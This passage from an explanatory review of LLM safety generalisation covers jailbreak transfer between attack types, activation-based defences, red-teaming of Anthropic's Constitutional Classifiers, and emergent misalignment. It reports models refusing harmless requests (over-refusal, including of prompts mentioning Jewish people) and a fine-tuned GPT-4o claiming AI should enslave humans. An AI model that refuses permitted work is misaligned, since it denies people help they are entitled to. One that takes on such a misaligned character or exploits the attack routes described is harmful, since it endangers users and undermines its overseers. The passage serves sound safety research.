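Training on one type of attack protected the model almost completely against new requests of that type. It gave at best partial protection against the other two types, and no training helped with C unless it included C. The last row shows the benefit of training on all three types, but not how the model would handle a fourth.

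The training contained only single requests, so conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful answer over several turns are a better test of transfer. The trained OLMoE responded harmlessly 68% of the time on a fixed set of such conversations. Even a version extended to handle conversations did so only 45% to 55% of the time against attackers who adapted to its replies.

Liang and colleagues also found that ordinary safety training can produce refusals without fixing the experts behind the harmful answers. After they trained all of OLMoE's weights, it responded harmlessly to at least 99% of the attacks. When they forced it to use its original routing, that rate fell to between 54% and 61%, so much of the apparent improvement had come from sending the attacks to different experts. With their own method, the rate stayed at 94% or higher.

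Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, tried to cover more attacks without writing any. They shifted a model's internal activations in directions that made it answer harmful requests, then trained it to refuse despite those shifts. Earlier methods of this kind used one direction at a time, whereas they searched for many directions that change the model's behaviour in different ways.

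The earlier methods worked much better against attacks in other languages than against attacks based on program code. For Qwen2.5-7B, they cut the average harmfulness score from 16 to about 6 for other languages, but only from 23 to between 19 and 20 for code. The new method lowered the scores to 4 for other languages and 6 for code. The training didn't explicitly include either kind of attack, so variety in the internal shifts seems to have helped with both.

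Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number. The result shows that most of the 512 were redundant, but without a test of 64 similar directions, we can't tell whether variety mattered or any 64 would have worked as well.

Both defences also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Liang and colleagues' training on all three attacks raised the rate of these refusals from 5% to 24% for a Qwen model on one benchmark. On another benchmark, the activation method raised it from 5.6% to 12.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 10.0% to 19.5% for Llama-3-8B.

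### When harmless requests look harmful

Over-refusal is the opposite error. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines it as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary question about stopping a computer program. Its wording resembles a request about killing someone, and a model that generalises too broadly treats the two alike.

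A simple calculation shows how training on harmful requests can cause this. Suppose a model refuses when a request's score is high enough, and the score includes one weight if the request has a violent verb and another if it has a living victim. A harmful request has both features, and the Python question has only the verb. If one training step on the harmful request raises each weight by 0.1, that request's score rises by 0.2 and the Python question's by 0.1. Only harmless examples that contain violent verbs will lower the verb's weight again.

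Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, describe the same effect in a real model. For a harmless request that resembles harmful ones, they define a margin

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

Let h be the direction in which training on harmful requests moves the model's weights. Let r be the direction that would make refusing the harmless request more likely, and a the direction that would make answering it more likely. A small step of size η along h changes the margin by about

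η h·(r − a)

The margin rises if h points more towards r than towards a, as it did in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. The directions for different harmful requests were also very similar, so their effects added up, while the directions for harmless requests were more scattered. This helps explain why a model can refuse harmless requests even when every label in its training data is correct.

The researchers also plotted the model's internal representations in two dimensions. Harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more in later layers. The plots are weaker evidence than the training directions, because two groups can overlap in two dimensions and still be separate in the full space.

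### How common is over-refusal?

XSTest and OR-Bench are two widely used benchmarks. XSTest pairs safe requests with similar unsafe ones to test whether a model can tell them apart, since a model that refused everything would fail the safe half. It includes words with two meanings, figures of speech and questions about historical events. OR-Bench is a large set of automatically generated requests that look risky but are harmless, in ten categories such as deception, violence and self-harm.

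Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with publicly available weights. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. The model with the lowest refusal rate, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, complied with 29.71% of harmful requests. But Airavata, which had the highest refusal rate, complied with 11.70%, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.80% of harmless requests and complying with 0.16% of harmful ones.

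Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two kinds of error was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that how often a model refuses harmless requests barely predicts how safe it is. Deniz and colleagues found a clearer trade-off, with a correlation of −0.39 between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. The two results are compatible because, with only 21 models, the true correlation in the first could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41, and jailbreaks are a harder test than plain harmful requests. Even a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models.

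The table gives some of Deniz and colleagues' results. The fixed attacks are the same for every model, while the adaptive ones change in response to the model's replies.

| Model | Fixed attacks resisted | Adaptive attacks resisted | Harmless OR-Bench requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5% | 96% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8% | 75% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9% | 20% | 91.2% |
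| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7% | 99% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 99.8% | 88% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.7% | 2% | 95.0% |

The commercial models here are small versions from late 2025, so the figures don't show how the strongest current models behave. Refusal rates also depend on the benchmark. For example, gpt-oss-120B scored 92.2% on XSTest but answered only 14.8% of the OR-Bench requests. Results can also differ between OR-Bench tests. Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests in Al Hasan and Biswas's study and 5.6% in Chen, Wang and colleagues' study.

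Over-refusal affects some groups more than others. On a set of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Hateful prompts often name such groups, so a model can come to treat the name alone as a sign of harm.

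Models that accept audio also refuse harmless queries that sound harmful. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models on such queries, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Every model's average refusal rate fell when it also received a written description of the background, which suggests that some refusals came from missing context.

### Filling the gaps with synthetic examples

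If safety training is too sparse, developers can generate examples to fill the gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built this way to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's request, and another scores the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

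The training data are generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers of both kinds, and other programs then translate or paraphrase them, or combine them with known types of attack. This adds harmful examples in unusual forms and harmless examples close to harmful ones, so the classifier learns from examples on both sides of the boundary.

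Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten test questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict for general use.

An improved version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, had many more harmless categories in its constitution. It blocked over 95% of attacks that used methods left out of its training data, while the same model without the classifiers blocked 14%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

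Sharma and colleagues also varied the training set. At a fixed false-alarm rate, classifiers trained on more examples, or on more ways of altering them, generally caught more attacks. This is fairly direct evidence that better coverage helps with unseen attacks, at least within one subject and when the attacks share elements with known ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. A classifier that needs very little compute first reads the protected model's internal activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The new system adds only 3.5% as much compute as the previous one did.

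In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.073% for the previous system in the same study. The improvement is therefore smaller than a comparison with the original 0.38 points would suggest. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight test questions. At the previous system's rate, they would have found about four serious weaknesses. They would still have found one or none by chance roughly 12% of the time, so the evidence that the new system is more robust is encouraging but thin. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the test programme had broken an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

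These systems avoid much of the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness, partly because they cover only a narrow set of subjects, so most ordinary requests are far from the boundary between what is allowed and what is refused.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on prompts very different from the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what it thought about humans and AI. About a fifth of its answers were misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

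The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When users in the training examples requested the same insecure code for a security class, the fine-tuned model behaved almost normally on unrelated questions. Comparing only the answers would not have revealed the difference between the two training sets. Resemblance to the training data still had some effect, because misaligned answers became more common when the questions called for a code-like format.

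In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. It appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found an internal feature associated with toxic characters (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Strengthening this feature increased the misalignment, and weakening it reduced it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

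A plausible explanation is that a general change of character fits the training examples more easily than a special rule about code. The model then treats unrelated questions as similar because it answers them all in the same character. This is consistent with the poisoning experiments in which clean data changed how far a trait spread.

Betley and colleagues' model still refused most openly harmful requests, unlike a model fine-tuned to comply with them, so emergent misalignment is not simply a failure to refuse. In emergent misalignment, a learned behaviour spreads much further than its trainers would expect, whereas in mismatched generalisation it spreads too little.

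### What counts as a nearby text?

Text has no agreed equivalent of the perturbation budget that researchers set for images. Counting changed words would be a poor substitute because it doesn't track changes in meaning. Removing the last word from "How to kill a python process" turns a question about software into one about a snake, while translating the original question changes nearly every word but keeps its meaning.

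Researchers can also measure the distance between requests using a model's internal representations, but the result depends on the model and the layer. In Chen, Hao and colleagues' plots, the same harmful and harmless requests were separated at one layer and mixed together at another. Emergent misalignment makes distance harder to judge, since questions with no obvious connection to the training examples were close enough for fine-tuning to affect the model's answers.

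The correct label for a request can be uncertain too. A malicious file is malicious whoever submits it, but whether a model should answer a question about poisons may depend on the user's purpose and the developer's policy. Also, people usually jailbreak a model to use an ability it already has, rather than to cause an error.

Without a measure of distance, the sparse-data explanation can become circular. A researcher can say that an attack worked because it was far from the safety training, then cite its success as evidence of the distance. Experiments that control the training data avoid this. Liang and colleagues knew which attacks their model had trained on, so they could show that protection often didn't extend to others. Sharma and colleagues also tested their classifiers on methods they had left out of training. These experiments didn't require a definition of distance, but their results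 can't be used to predict how well a model will handle a new type of attack.
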